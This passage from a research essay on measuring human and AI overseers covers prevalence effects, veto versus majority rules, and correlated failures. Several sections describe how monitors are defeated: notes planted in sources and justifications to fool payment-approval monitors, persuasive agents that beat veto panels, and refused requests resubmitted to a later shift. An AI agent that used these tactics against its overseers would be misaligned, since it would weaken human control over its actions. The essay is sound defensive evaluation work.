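which is less than p whenever p is between 0 and one half. With 51.1% misses, p is 0.489, and the formula gives 0.484 for three voters. The same reasoning gives 0.476 for seven, so under these simple assumptions the loss is small, but extra judgments make the answer worse instead of better. Real voters also tend to err on the same items, which matters for schemes with several overseers.

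When 90% of the images were blasts, individuals mistook more than half of the healthy cells for blasts, and crowds did worse. If people treat release requests the same way, a test in which 90% of requests are illegitimate could make competent gatekeepers refuse most of the legitimate ones.

The second part is a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for prizes. A third of the images in each contest came with feedback and counted towards the score. The other two-thirds stood for the unlabelled images that a client would send, and the share of blasts among these was always 20%. Epping and colleagues set the share of blasts among the feedback images at either 20% or 50%. They also had some people answer yes or no and others give a probability with a slider.

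When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. When half of the feedback images were blasts, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two rates much closer together. The unlabelled images had the same mix in both conditions, so the feedback images had shaped how common people expected blasts to be.

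The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback. Making half of the feedback images blasts also raised the overall share of blasts that people saw from 20% to 30%. This increase may explain some of the change, though people would have had to notice it from images whose answers they never learned.

Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the answers afterwards. They adjusted each probability p with

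ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where f(p) is the corrected probability, β moves all the answers up or down, and α spreads them out or pulls them together. The feedback images, whose true labels the researchers knew, supplied the values of α and β. In the condition with 20% blasts in the feedback, correcting each person separately made matters worse, raising individual misses to about 60%. Averaging nine corrected answers and then correcting the average reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Without any correction, crowds answering yes or no missed 28%. Image-recognition models that the researchers trained on the different sets of labels showed much the same pattern of errors.

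Epping and colleagues recommend keeping one set of items for monitoring, with the same mix as real work, and another for feedback, with whatever mix best corrects people's bias. This suits a labelling service. But the experiment shows that feedback on one set changes decisions on the other, so a tester who wants to know how gatekeepers perform in their ordinary work must also give them the feedback they ordinarily get.

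### One good result may be enough to relax people

The order of requests may matter as well as their overall mix. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent and decided when its code was ready to hand over. Each person did two rounds of three tasks, and in each round the agent produced one correct program, one with an obvious failure, and one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks.

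When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, people found and fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they did so in only 1 of 11. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained after adjustment for task difficulty. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The comparison also covers only defective programs, so it can't show whether a visible failure made people quicker to reject correct ones.

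If the effect is real, an even mix makes human gatekeepers look more reliable than they are. At a q of 0.5, half of all illegitimate requests directly follow another illegitimate one, while at 0.99 only one in a hundred does. Most illegitimate requests in real work arrive after a long run of acceptable ones, when people would be least suspicious. Rarity can't explain every miss, though, because people in this study failed to resolve 43 of the 71 silent defects even though two-thirds of the agent's programs were faulty.

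### Even, realistic or several mixes

The best mix depends on what the tester wants to know. The table compares three designs, each with 30 illegitimate requests per mix.

| Design | Requests needed | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix (q = 0.5) | 60 | Comparing sensitivity (d′) cheaply | People may be more suspicious than at work |
| Realistic mix (q = 0.99) | 3,000 | Predicting H and F in actual use | Long, and still imprecise about H |
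| Several mixes (q = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95) | 810 | Seeing how H and F change with the mix | One mix can affect decisions in the next |

For a model that judges each request separately, an even mix is usually enough, because the tester can calculate results for any other q. For people, testing at several mixes seems the best compromise. If H falls from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.65 as q rises, readers know that the even-mix figure is too optimistic, even if the exact value at a q of 0.99 is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the size of the criterion shift and the gap in prevalence, which somewhat supports projecting a trend. But few of the studies they reviewed went below 1% prevalence, so a projection to a q of 0.999 (0.1% prevalence) would be mostly guesswork.

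The order in which people see the mixes can affect their decisions. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who began with a short block containing many targets and full feedback stayed more willing to report targets in later blocks where they were rare. The tester can avoid this carry-over by giving each mix to a different group of people, or reduce its effect on the comparison by varying the order. The same scenarios should appear at every mix, with different people seeing different versions, so that a change in H doesn't just reflect harder requests.

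### The price of realism

If q is 0.99, a tester needs about 3,000 requests to include 30 illegitimate ones. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional approval screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues. At that pace, one person would need nearly 14 hours to make 3,000 decisions. The estimate of H would still be imprecise. If the gatekeeper refused 27 of the 30 illegitimate requests, H would be 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.97.

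Finding the 2,970 legitimate requests is also difficult. A tester could take them from real logs, but if 1% of the logged requests were illegitimate, about 30 would be mislabelled as legitimate, as many as the illegitimate requests the tester had planted. The test would then penalise a gatekeeper for correctly refusing the mislabelled requests.

Dividing the work among 100 people, with 30 requests each, solves the problem of time, but about 74% of them would see no illegitimate requests, and 30 decisions may be too few for anyone to learn how rare such requests are. Pooling many people does work for estimating a single average. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, for example, H is accurate to within about two percentage points. But H is little help in judging any one tester, because each made only one decision that counted towards it.

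Another option is to insert test requests into real work, as Evans and colleagues did with test cases for radiologists. They judged a low-prevalence test in the laboratory impractical because it would have needed thousands of normal cases, which the clinic already supplied. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. A company could add occasional test requests to a gatekeeper's queue, with software that blocks the requested action even if the gatekeeper approves it. The gatekeepers should agree to this in advance, as the radiologists did. This method is slow, because adding test requests faster would change the mix of requests it is meant to preserve.

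### Random draws and countable quotas

A tester also has to decide how to turn the chosen mix into a sequence of requests. With independent random draws, every request has the same probability of being legitimate, whatever came before. With a fixed quota, the tester sets the exact number of each kind and shuffles them. A quota guarantees the intended mix, but gatekeepers who know or guess it can keep count of the requests they have seen and estimate how many of each kind remain.

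Suppose a test has ten legitimate and ten illegitimate requests, the gatekeeper knows this, and the tester reveals the right answer after each decision. The gatekeeper can then keep count and guess whichever kind has more left, without reading any requests. This strategy gets 12.3 of the 20 right on average, or 62%, compared with 50% for blind guessing, and it always gets the last request right. Counting gives no advantage if the tester instead picks each request's type independently at random.

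People who get no feedback can count only their own answers, but that count may still influence them. In the cell-image experiments, a block of 80 images at 10% prevalence contained eight blasts. The students knew the percentage, so one who had already reported eight blasts had a reason to stop looking.

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues used a particularly small quota of one task of each kind per round, and the kinds came in the same order in both rounds. Participants saw their results after the first round. One said that after failing a task, they suspected "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They may have improved because they learned to check code better, because they learned what kind of test they were taking, or both.

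Independent draws fit well with matched pairs. For each scenario and each gatekeeper, the tester can draw a random number and show the legitimate version with probability q and the illegitimate version otherwise. Nobody can then use earlier requests to predict whether the next one will be legitimate. The tester can truthfully announce that each request has probability q of being legitimate, or announce nothing if real gatekeepers wouldn't know the share.

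The disadvantage is that the number of illegitimate requests varies by chance. With 3,000 draws at a q of 0.99, it will usually fall between about 20 and 40. A tester who wants a 95% chance of getting at least 30 needs about 3,950 requests. If that is too many, the tester can fix the total number of illegitimate requests and distribute them randomly among the gatekeepers. Gatekeepers who count the illegitimate requests they have seen can still infer almost nothing about what they will see next.

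## Scoring schemes in which several overseers can each veto

Under an any-veto rule, a request takes effect only if every overseer approves it. Suppose n overseers judge each request independently, and each refuses an illegitimate request with probability h and a legitimate one with probability f. An illegitimate request gets through only if all n overseers miss it, which has probability (1 − h)ⁿ. A legitimate request gets through only if none of them raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The scheme as a whole therefore has

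H = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table uses overseers with an h of 0.7 and an f of 0.1.

| Overseers | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.65 |

H is close to its maximum by the third overseer, while F keeps rising as more are added. A tester who used only illegitimate requests would measure H but not F, and so could recommend adding overseers indefinitely.

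### A fair comparison with one overseer

Three overseers seem to cut wrongful releases from 30% to under 3%, but they also refuse 27% of legitimate requests. A single overseer that refused that many would also stop more illegitimate requests. An overseer with an h of 0.7 and an f of 0.1 has a d′ of 1.81. If it becomes stricter until F is 0.271, then z(H) = 1.81 − 0.61 = 1.20, so H is about 0.88. The scheme therefore raises H from 0.88 to 0.97, rather than from 0.70 to 0.97.

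Cutting misses from 12% to 3% is still a real gain, but it may not justify paying three people instead of one.

A tester can also make the comparison at the single overseer's F of 0.10. To keep the scheme's F that low, each of the three overseers can refuse only 3.5% of legitimate requests. Each then catches only about half of the illegitimate ones, but together they catch 87%, compared with 70% for one overseer.

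### Majorities and other thresholds

An any-veto rule is the strictest of the rules that block a request when at least k of n overseers refuse it. In the middle columns of this table, each overseer has an h of 0.7 and an f of 0.1. In the last column, the overseers keep the same d′ but shift their cut-offs so that the scheme's F is 0.10.

| Rule | H | F | H when F is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
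| Three overseers, one refusal blocks | 0.973 | 0.271 | 0.87 |
| Three overseers, two refusals block | 0.784 | 0.028 | 0.92 |
| Three overseers, three refusals block | 0.343 | 0.001 | 0.88 |

A majority rule performs better than a veto when both rules refuse the same share of legitimate requests, though it looks much weaker if the tester reads only the H column. The overseers would do better still if they could average their impressions instead of counting votes, because d′ would grow by a factor of √3 and H would reach 0.97 at the same F.

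Real groups show a similar pattern. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, members of groups of five or seven each voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. The groups performed best under a simple majority and worse as the rule required more votes. But nobody was trying to persuade these voters, and a majority helps only when most members are usually right, which wasn't so for the crowds looking for rare blood cells.

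If the overseers can't or won't shift their cut-offs, the best rule also depends on how bad a wrongful release is relative to a wrongful refusal. With 99% of requests legitimate, the any-veto rule loses fewer points than the majority rule in the table only when a wrongful release is more than about 127 times as bad.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) examines the same trade-off in organisations that choose projects. It compares a "hierarchy", in which a project goes ahead only if two bureaus accept it, with a "polyarchy", in which a project rejected by one firm can go to another. If each bureau or firm accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is never negative, so a polyarchy accepts more of both the good and the bad projects.

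Which structure does better depends on the mix of projects and on what each error costs. In the notation used here, requiring two approvals is better than letting either overseer approve when

(1 − q) × R × h(1 − h) > q × f(1 − f)

For the overseers above, R has to exceed 1.7 if 80% of requests are legitimate and 42 if 99% are. Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that a better set of candidate projects favours the polyarchy. In a later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), they also worked out the best committee size and level of consensus, taking into account the cost of each extra evaluation.

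A company can accidentally turn a hierarchy into a polyarchy if its overseers work in rotation and an agent may resubmit a refused request on the next shift. An illegitimate request then stays blocked only if every overseer who sees it refuses. If the overseers judge independently, H falls from 0.70 to 0.34 after three shifts, even though no overseer has become more lenient. A test of rotating overseers should either include resubmissions or state that the system forbids them.

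### Overseers who fail together

The formulas for H and F assume that overseers make their mistakes independently. If three overseers instead always give the same answer, H is 0.70 and F is 0.10 under every rule in the table, so the second and third overseers add nothing. This could happen with three copies of one model that read the same file and answer deterministically.

Real overseers probably fall somewhere in between. One editorial comment on *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* was that errors are probably not independent as a rule, either in nature or in laboratory experiments with animals and people.

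*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a shared failure. Most of the time, nine language-model workers err independently at one rate. Occasionally a shared failure occurs, and they all err at a different rate. The same idea shows what a persuasive agent could do to an any-veto scheme. Suppose the agent has an argument that works for a quarter of its illegitimate requests. Each overseer refuses only 10% of those and 90% of the rest, so h is still 0.70 on average. The chance that all three overseers miss an illegitimate request is

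0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 0.183

H is therefore 0.82 instead of 0.97. If the false alarms remain independent, F is still 0.271, and the scheme does worse than the single stricter overseer, which had an H of 0.88 at the same F. Going from three overseers to ten raises H only to 0.91 and F to 0.65.

Overseers can also fail together when nobody is persuading them, because some requests are harder than others. If every overseer catches all of the blatant half of the illegitimate requests and 40% of the subtle half, h is again 0.70, but three overseers together reach only 0.89. A tester can detect either problem by comparing the scheme's measured H with the value the formula predicts from the individual rates. To find out whether persuasion is responsible, the tester has to make this comparison separately for plain and persuasive requests.

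### Twelve monitors on payment approval

The closest published test of a veto scheme under persuasion is in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026). An AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and language-model monitors check the payee, account, amount and reference against the records. Letting a fraudulent payment through is a wrongful release, and blocking a correct one is a wrongful refusal.

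Zanolini used four small models and three sources: the invoice e-mail, the company's own vendor record and the supplier's web portal. Each model read each source separately, making twelve monitors. An attacker could forge a source or plant a note in it, but only the four monitors that read that source would see the change. The attacker could also add text to the agent's justification for the payment, which all twelve read. Another language model rewrote the notes repeatedly and kept whichever wording worked best.

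The two kinds of error had different causes. Monitors approved frauds almost only when their own source was corrupt, and the monitors on the other two sources still caught the fraud. But notes in the justification made monitors on all three sources block correct payments. Under attack, monitors that read the same source tended to fail together, and the model they ran made little difference. This is a problem for designs that seek independence by mixing models from different developers but give them all the same file.

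Zanolini then applied different approval rules to the recorded verdicts. The table compares the rules at settings that let almost no frauds through (at most 0.2% in the pilot).

| Rule | Correct payments blocked, pilot | Correct payments blocked, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals must come from at least two sources | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 11.5% | 7.4% |
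| Majority | 47.8% | 57.1% |
| All twelve must approve | 98.5% | – |

The any-veto rule in the last row was useless in this setting. Even without an attacker, twelve monitors that each wrongly refused 5% of payments would together refuse 46% if they erred independently. But most of the correct payments in the test carried an attack intended to get them blocked, so the 98.5% figure doesn't estimate how often the rule would block ordinary payments.

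The any-veto rule also did badly with much stronger models. With three monitors running Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, one for each source, a rule requiring two approvals out of three made no mistakes on the held-out attacks. Requiring all three blocked 31% of correct payments, since anyone who can corrupt one record can trigger a veto. Opus also refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice e-mail contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering but gave no instruction. Each such refusal stops a payment under the any-veto rule, but under the two-out-of-three rule the payment still goes through if the other two monitors approve.

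The two-source rule also has a weakness. One planted note made ten of the twelve small monitors vote against correct payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice. A forged invoice could produce the same two approvals for a fraud, so no rule can distinguish the two cases by the votes alone. Zanolini had predicted before the second study that no attack would do this, and reports the failure as a negative result. Adding a thirteenth monitor solved the problem for the attacks in the study. This monitor is an ordinary program that compares the payment with the vendor record and can't be persuaded.

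Zanolini's study therefore tests a veto scheme on legitimate and illegitimate requests with persuasive text written by a model, but the notes attached to correct payments argued for blocking them. An agent trying to get its requests past a gatekeeper would argue for approval whether or not they were legitimate, and F could be much lower under that kind of persuasion. The notes were also fixed text rather than a conversation, and the overseers were all models that never discussed a case. No published test appears to have given human overseers under a veto rule a mix of legitimate and illegitimate requests argued by a persuasive model.

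### When only the last approval seems to matter

Zanolini's monitors judged each payment separately and a rule combined their verdicts afterwards, so no monitor had a reason to rely on the others, as people who know they're on a panel might. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) describes how such reliance could undermine a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who takes this into account should reason as if they all had, which would be strong evidence of guilt, and may then vote to convict despite privately thinking the defendant is innocent.

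An any-veto rule has the same structure, with approval in place of conviction. Suppose three overseers each have an h of 0.7 and an f of 0.1, 80% of requests are legitimate, and a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. An overseer should then refuse any request with more than a one-in-three chance of being illegitimate.

1. A request looks wrong to one overseer. Considered alone, it has a 64% chance of being illegitimate, so the overseer should refuse.
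2. The overseer's decision matters only if the other two approve. If either of them refuses, the request stays blocked anyway.
3. Two approvals are nine times as likely for a legitimate request (0.9²) as for an illegitimate one (0.3²).
4. If the other two have approved, the chance that the request is illegitimate is only 16%, so the overseer should approve.

If all the overseers always reasoned this way, their approvals would carry no information. In the model, they end up approving requests that look wrong just often enough that approving and refusing seem equally good. The table shows the results for the same requests and costs.

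| Overseers | Approve a request that looks wrong | H | F | H if they followed their own impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 28% of the time | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 82% of the time | 0.79 | 0.19 | Almost 1 |

Twelve overseers let through more than twice as many illegitimate requests as two overseers did. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved the corresponding result for juries, that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

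The argument assumes that the overseers care about the joint outcome and not about who gets the blame, know the rule, and trust the others to use their own judgment. It also assumes that they work through the reasoning, or at least act as if they had, and vote without talking to each other first. The premise about blame seems doubtful in many workplaces. If a log shows who approved a disastrous request, an overseer has a good reason to refuse even when colleagues have approved. But an overseer who simply assumes that someone else will catch a bad request becomes careless in much the same way, without any game theory.

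*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replies by changing the model in two ways. One version allows mistrials, so a jury that can't agree doesn't automatically acquit. A juror's vote then also matters when all the others want to acquit, so the juror has less reason to assume the defendant is guilty. The other lets jurors communicate before they vote. For both versions, the paper gives conditions under which voting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no juror could do better by changing only their own vote. When jurors vote honestly, unanimity gives a lower chance of error than any other voting rule.

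Overseers could escalate a split vote, the equivalent of a mistrial, instead of treating it as a refusal. They could also communicate before voting, through something as simple as a non-binding straw poll, which should work if they roughly agree on how bad each mistake is. But an overseer who cares much more than the others about getting work done has a reason to keep a suspicion quiet. It's also unclear whether a veto encourages people to talk. Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

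*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found evidence that people vote strategically. It tested groups of three or six, under majority or unanimity rule, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. These individual votes roughly matched Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions, but the groups' final decisions fit them less well.

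A few people who ignore the strategic reasoning could greatly change a group's decisions. If one of the 12 overseers in the table followed their own impressions, H would rise from 0.79 to 0.93. The votes are therefore evidence that overseers become more lenient when others can also refuse, but weaker evidence that the scheme as a whole gets worse.

### What to record

Testers should record more than the group's decision, because that decision alone can't show whether the overseers judged requests well, relied on each other, or benefited from discussion.

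*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed research on whether groups are more or less biased than individuals and found no clear or general pattern. The effect of discussion therefore has to be measured for each scheme, which requires each overseer's private verdict from before any discussion.

If two overseers privately want to refuse a request but the group approves it after discussion, the discussion has removed two vetoes. Whether that was good depends on whether the request was legitimate, so the tester should separately count the correct and wrongful refusals that discussion removed.

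One message sent to every overseer can fool them all at once. If the agent has to persuade each one separately, the overseers' mistakes may be less correlated, though the agent could use what it learns in one conversation to do better in the next.

**Results by overseer.** Three overseers with h values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 average 0.7, but if they work in rotation and the agent can choose when to ask, the relevant figure is 0.5. Under an any-veto rule, the overseer with the highest f blocks the most legitimate work. One overseer that always refuses gives the scheme an H and an F of 1, however good the others are.

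In a two-person rule, the second overseer often sees only what the first has approved. In the earlier example with blatant and subtle requests, the first overseer catches every blatant request, so the second sees only subtle ones and appears to catch 40% of illegitimate requests instead of 70%. To compare the two fairly, the tester should have both judge every request, even if the real scheme wouldn't.

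### A complete test plan

The following plan tests whether three human overseers, each with a veto, do better than one. As in the payroll example, a file may leave the company only while a manager's approval is in force.

1. **Requests.** The tester writes 40 scenarios, each in the four versions described earlier (legitimate or illegitimate, plain or with an argument for release), which makes 160 requests in all. Independent labellers check them before the test.
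2. **People.** Of 180 participants, a random 60 work alone and the other 120 form 40 panels of three. Panel members know that any one of them can block a request.
3. **Mix.** Each person working alone and each panel sees one version of every scenario. An independent random draw makes each request legitimate with probability 0.8 and adds an argument with probability 0.5. On average, this gives 32 legitimate and 8 illegitimate requests.
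4. **Persuader.** One language model writes all the arguments from the same instructions and with the same length limit. For 20 of the panels it sends one message to all three members, and for the other 20 it writes to each member separately.
5. **Decisions.** Participants privately rate each request on the earlier six-point scale, where 6 means certainly illegitimate, and approve or refuse it. If a panel is split, its members talk for up to two minutes and vote again. Nobody learns the right answers until the end.
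6. **Payment.** Everyone can earn a bonus, and a wrongful release costs five times as much of it as a wrongful refusal. The tester explains this in advance.

The private decisions would take about 26 minutes if people spend as long on each request as those who used the full log in the approval-interface study. If h is 0.7 and f is 0.1, a panel would split on about 14 of the 40 requests, so the session would last roughly an hour.

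Comparing the decisions of people working alone with the private votes of panel members tests the pivotal-vote argument directly. If the panel members, before any discussion, refuse fewer illegitimate requests than the people working alone, they are probably relying on each other. A test of this size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in h from 0.70 to 0.60.

Before collecting any data, the tester writes down which results to report. The table shows example results, and all the figures are invented. The losses assume that 99% of requests in actual use are legitimate, compared with 80% in the test.

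| | H (95% interval) | F (95% interval) | H with F held to 10% | Points lost per 1,000 requests, R = 10 | R = 50 | R = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 0.70 (0.65–0.75) | 0.10 (0.07–0.13) | 0.70 | 129 | 249 | 1,599 |
| Panel, any veto | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 0.24 (0.19–0.29) | 0.80 | 248 | 288 | 738 |
| Same panels, majority of private votes | 0.74 (0.68–0.80) | 0.05 (0.03–0.07) | 0.82 | 76 | 180 | 1,350 |
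| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | – | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |

On these results, an organisation that considers a wrongful release 10 or 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should use a majority vote, and one that considers it 500 times as bad should give every overseer a veto. At a ratio of 10, a single overseer and the veto panel both do worse than approving everything, which readers wouldn't notice without that baseline. Readers should treat the majority row with some caution, because these participants knew they had a veto and might have voted differently under a majority rule.

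The tester can use the ratings to keep F at or below 10% by choosing the lowest cut-off that does so. For panels, the same cut-off applies to the highest of the three ratings. The tester should choose the cut-off on 20 of the scenarios and measure H on the other 20, to avoid a cut-off that happens to suit the data.

### Intervals when decisions aren't independent

The 40 panels make about 320 decisions on illegitimate requests and 1,280 on legitimate ones. They aren't independent, because a lenient panel tends to be lenient every time. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by

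1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions of that kind per panel and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same panel. If ρ is 0.1, the 320 decisions are worth about 188 independent ones, and the 1,280 are worth about 312. Adding more requests per panel therefore helps much less than adding more panels. The intervals in the table include this correction.

Scenarios cause the same problem. If one scenario has a confusing log, many panels will get it wrong, and those errors will reflect the scenario more than the panels. The tester can handle both with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws panels and scenarios at random from those in the test, with replacement, and recalculates H and F each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The tester could instead use a multilevel model with separate terms for people, panels and scenarios. Zanolini's bootstrap resampled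 whole attacks, because the same attack on 20 payments isn't 20 separate pieces of evidence.

### When a scheme makes no mistakes

A good veto scheme may release no illegitimate requests at all during a test, but this doesn't show that its rate of wrongful release is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no wrongful releases in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

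p = 3/N

By the rule of three, the true rate of wrongful release could still be about 1% after 300 trials without one. In the plan above, panels judge about 160 illegitimate requests that come with an argument. If they released none of them, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1.9%, and higher after allowing for clustering. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 independent trials with no wrongful releases.

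In Zanolini's example, an attacker model optimised its notes against Claude Opus 5.5, and none of 320 verdicts approved a fraud. The reported upper limit on the approval rate is 1.2%, slightly above the 0.9% given by the rule of three, because Zanolini uses a more cautious interval. But all 320 verdicts came from a few optimised notes, so they provide much less evidence about an attacker with different notes. Zanolini acknowledges that the limit applies only to the attacks in the study.

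The limits for several overseers can be multiplied only if the overseers fail independently. If each of three overseers makes no wrongful releases in 300 trials, each has a limit of about 1%, and multiplying the three gives a limit of about one in a million. But 300 trials without a failure provide no evidence about whether the overseers fail independently. If one argument can fool all three, the limit for the scheme is still about 1%.
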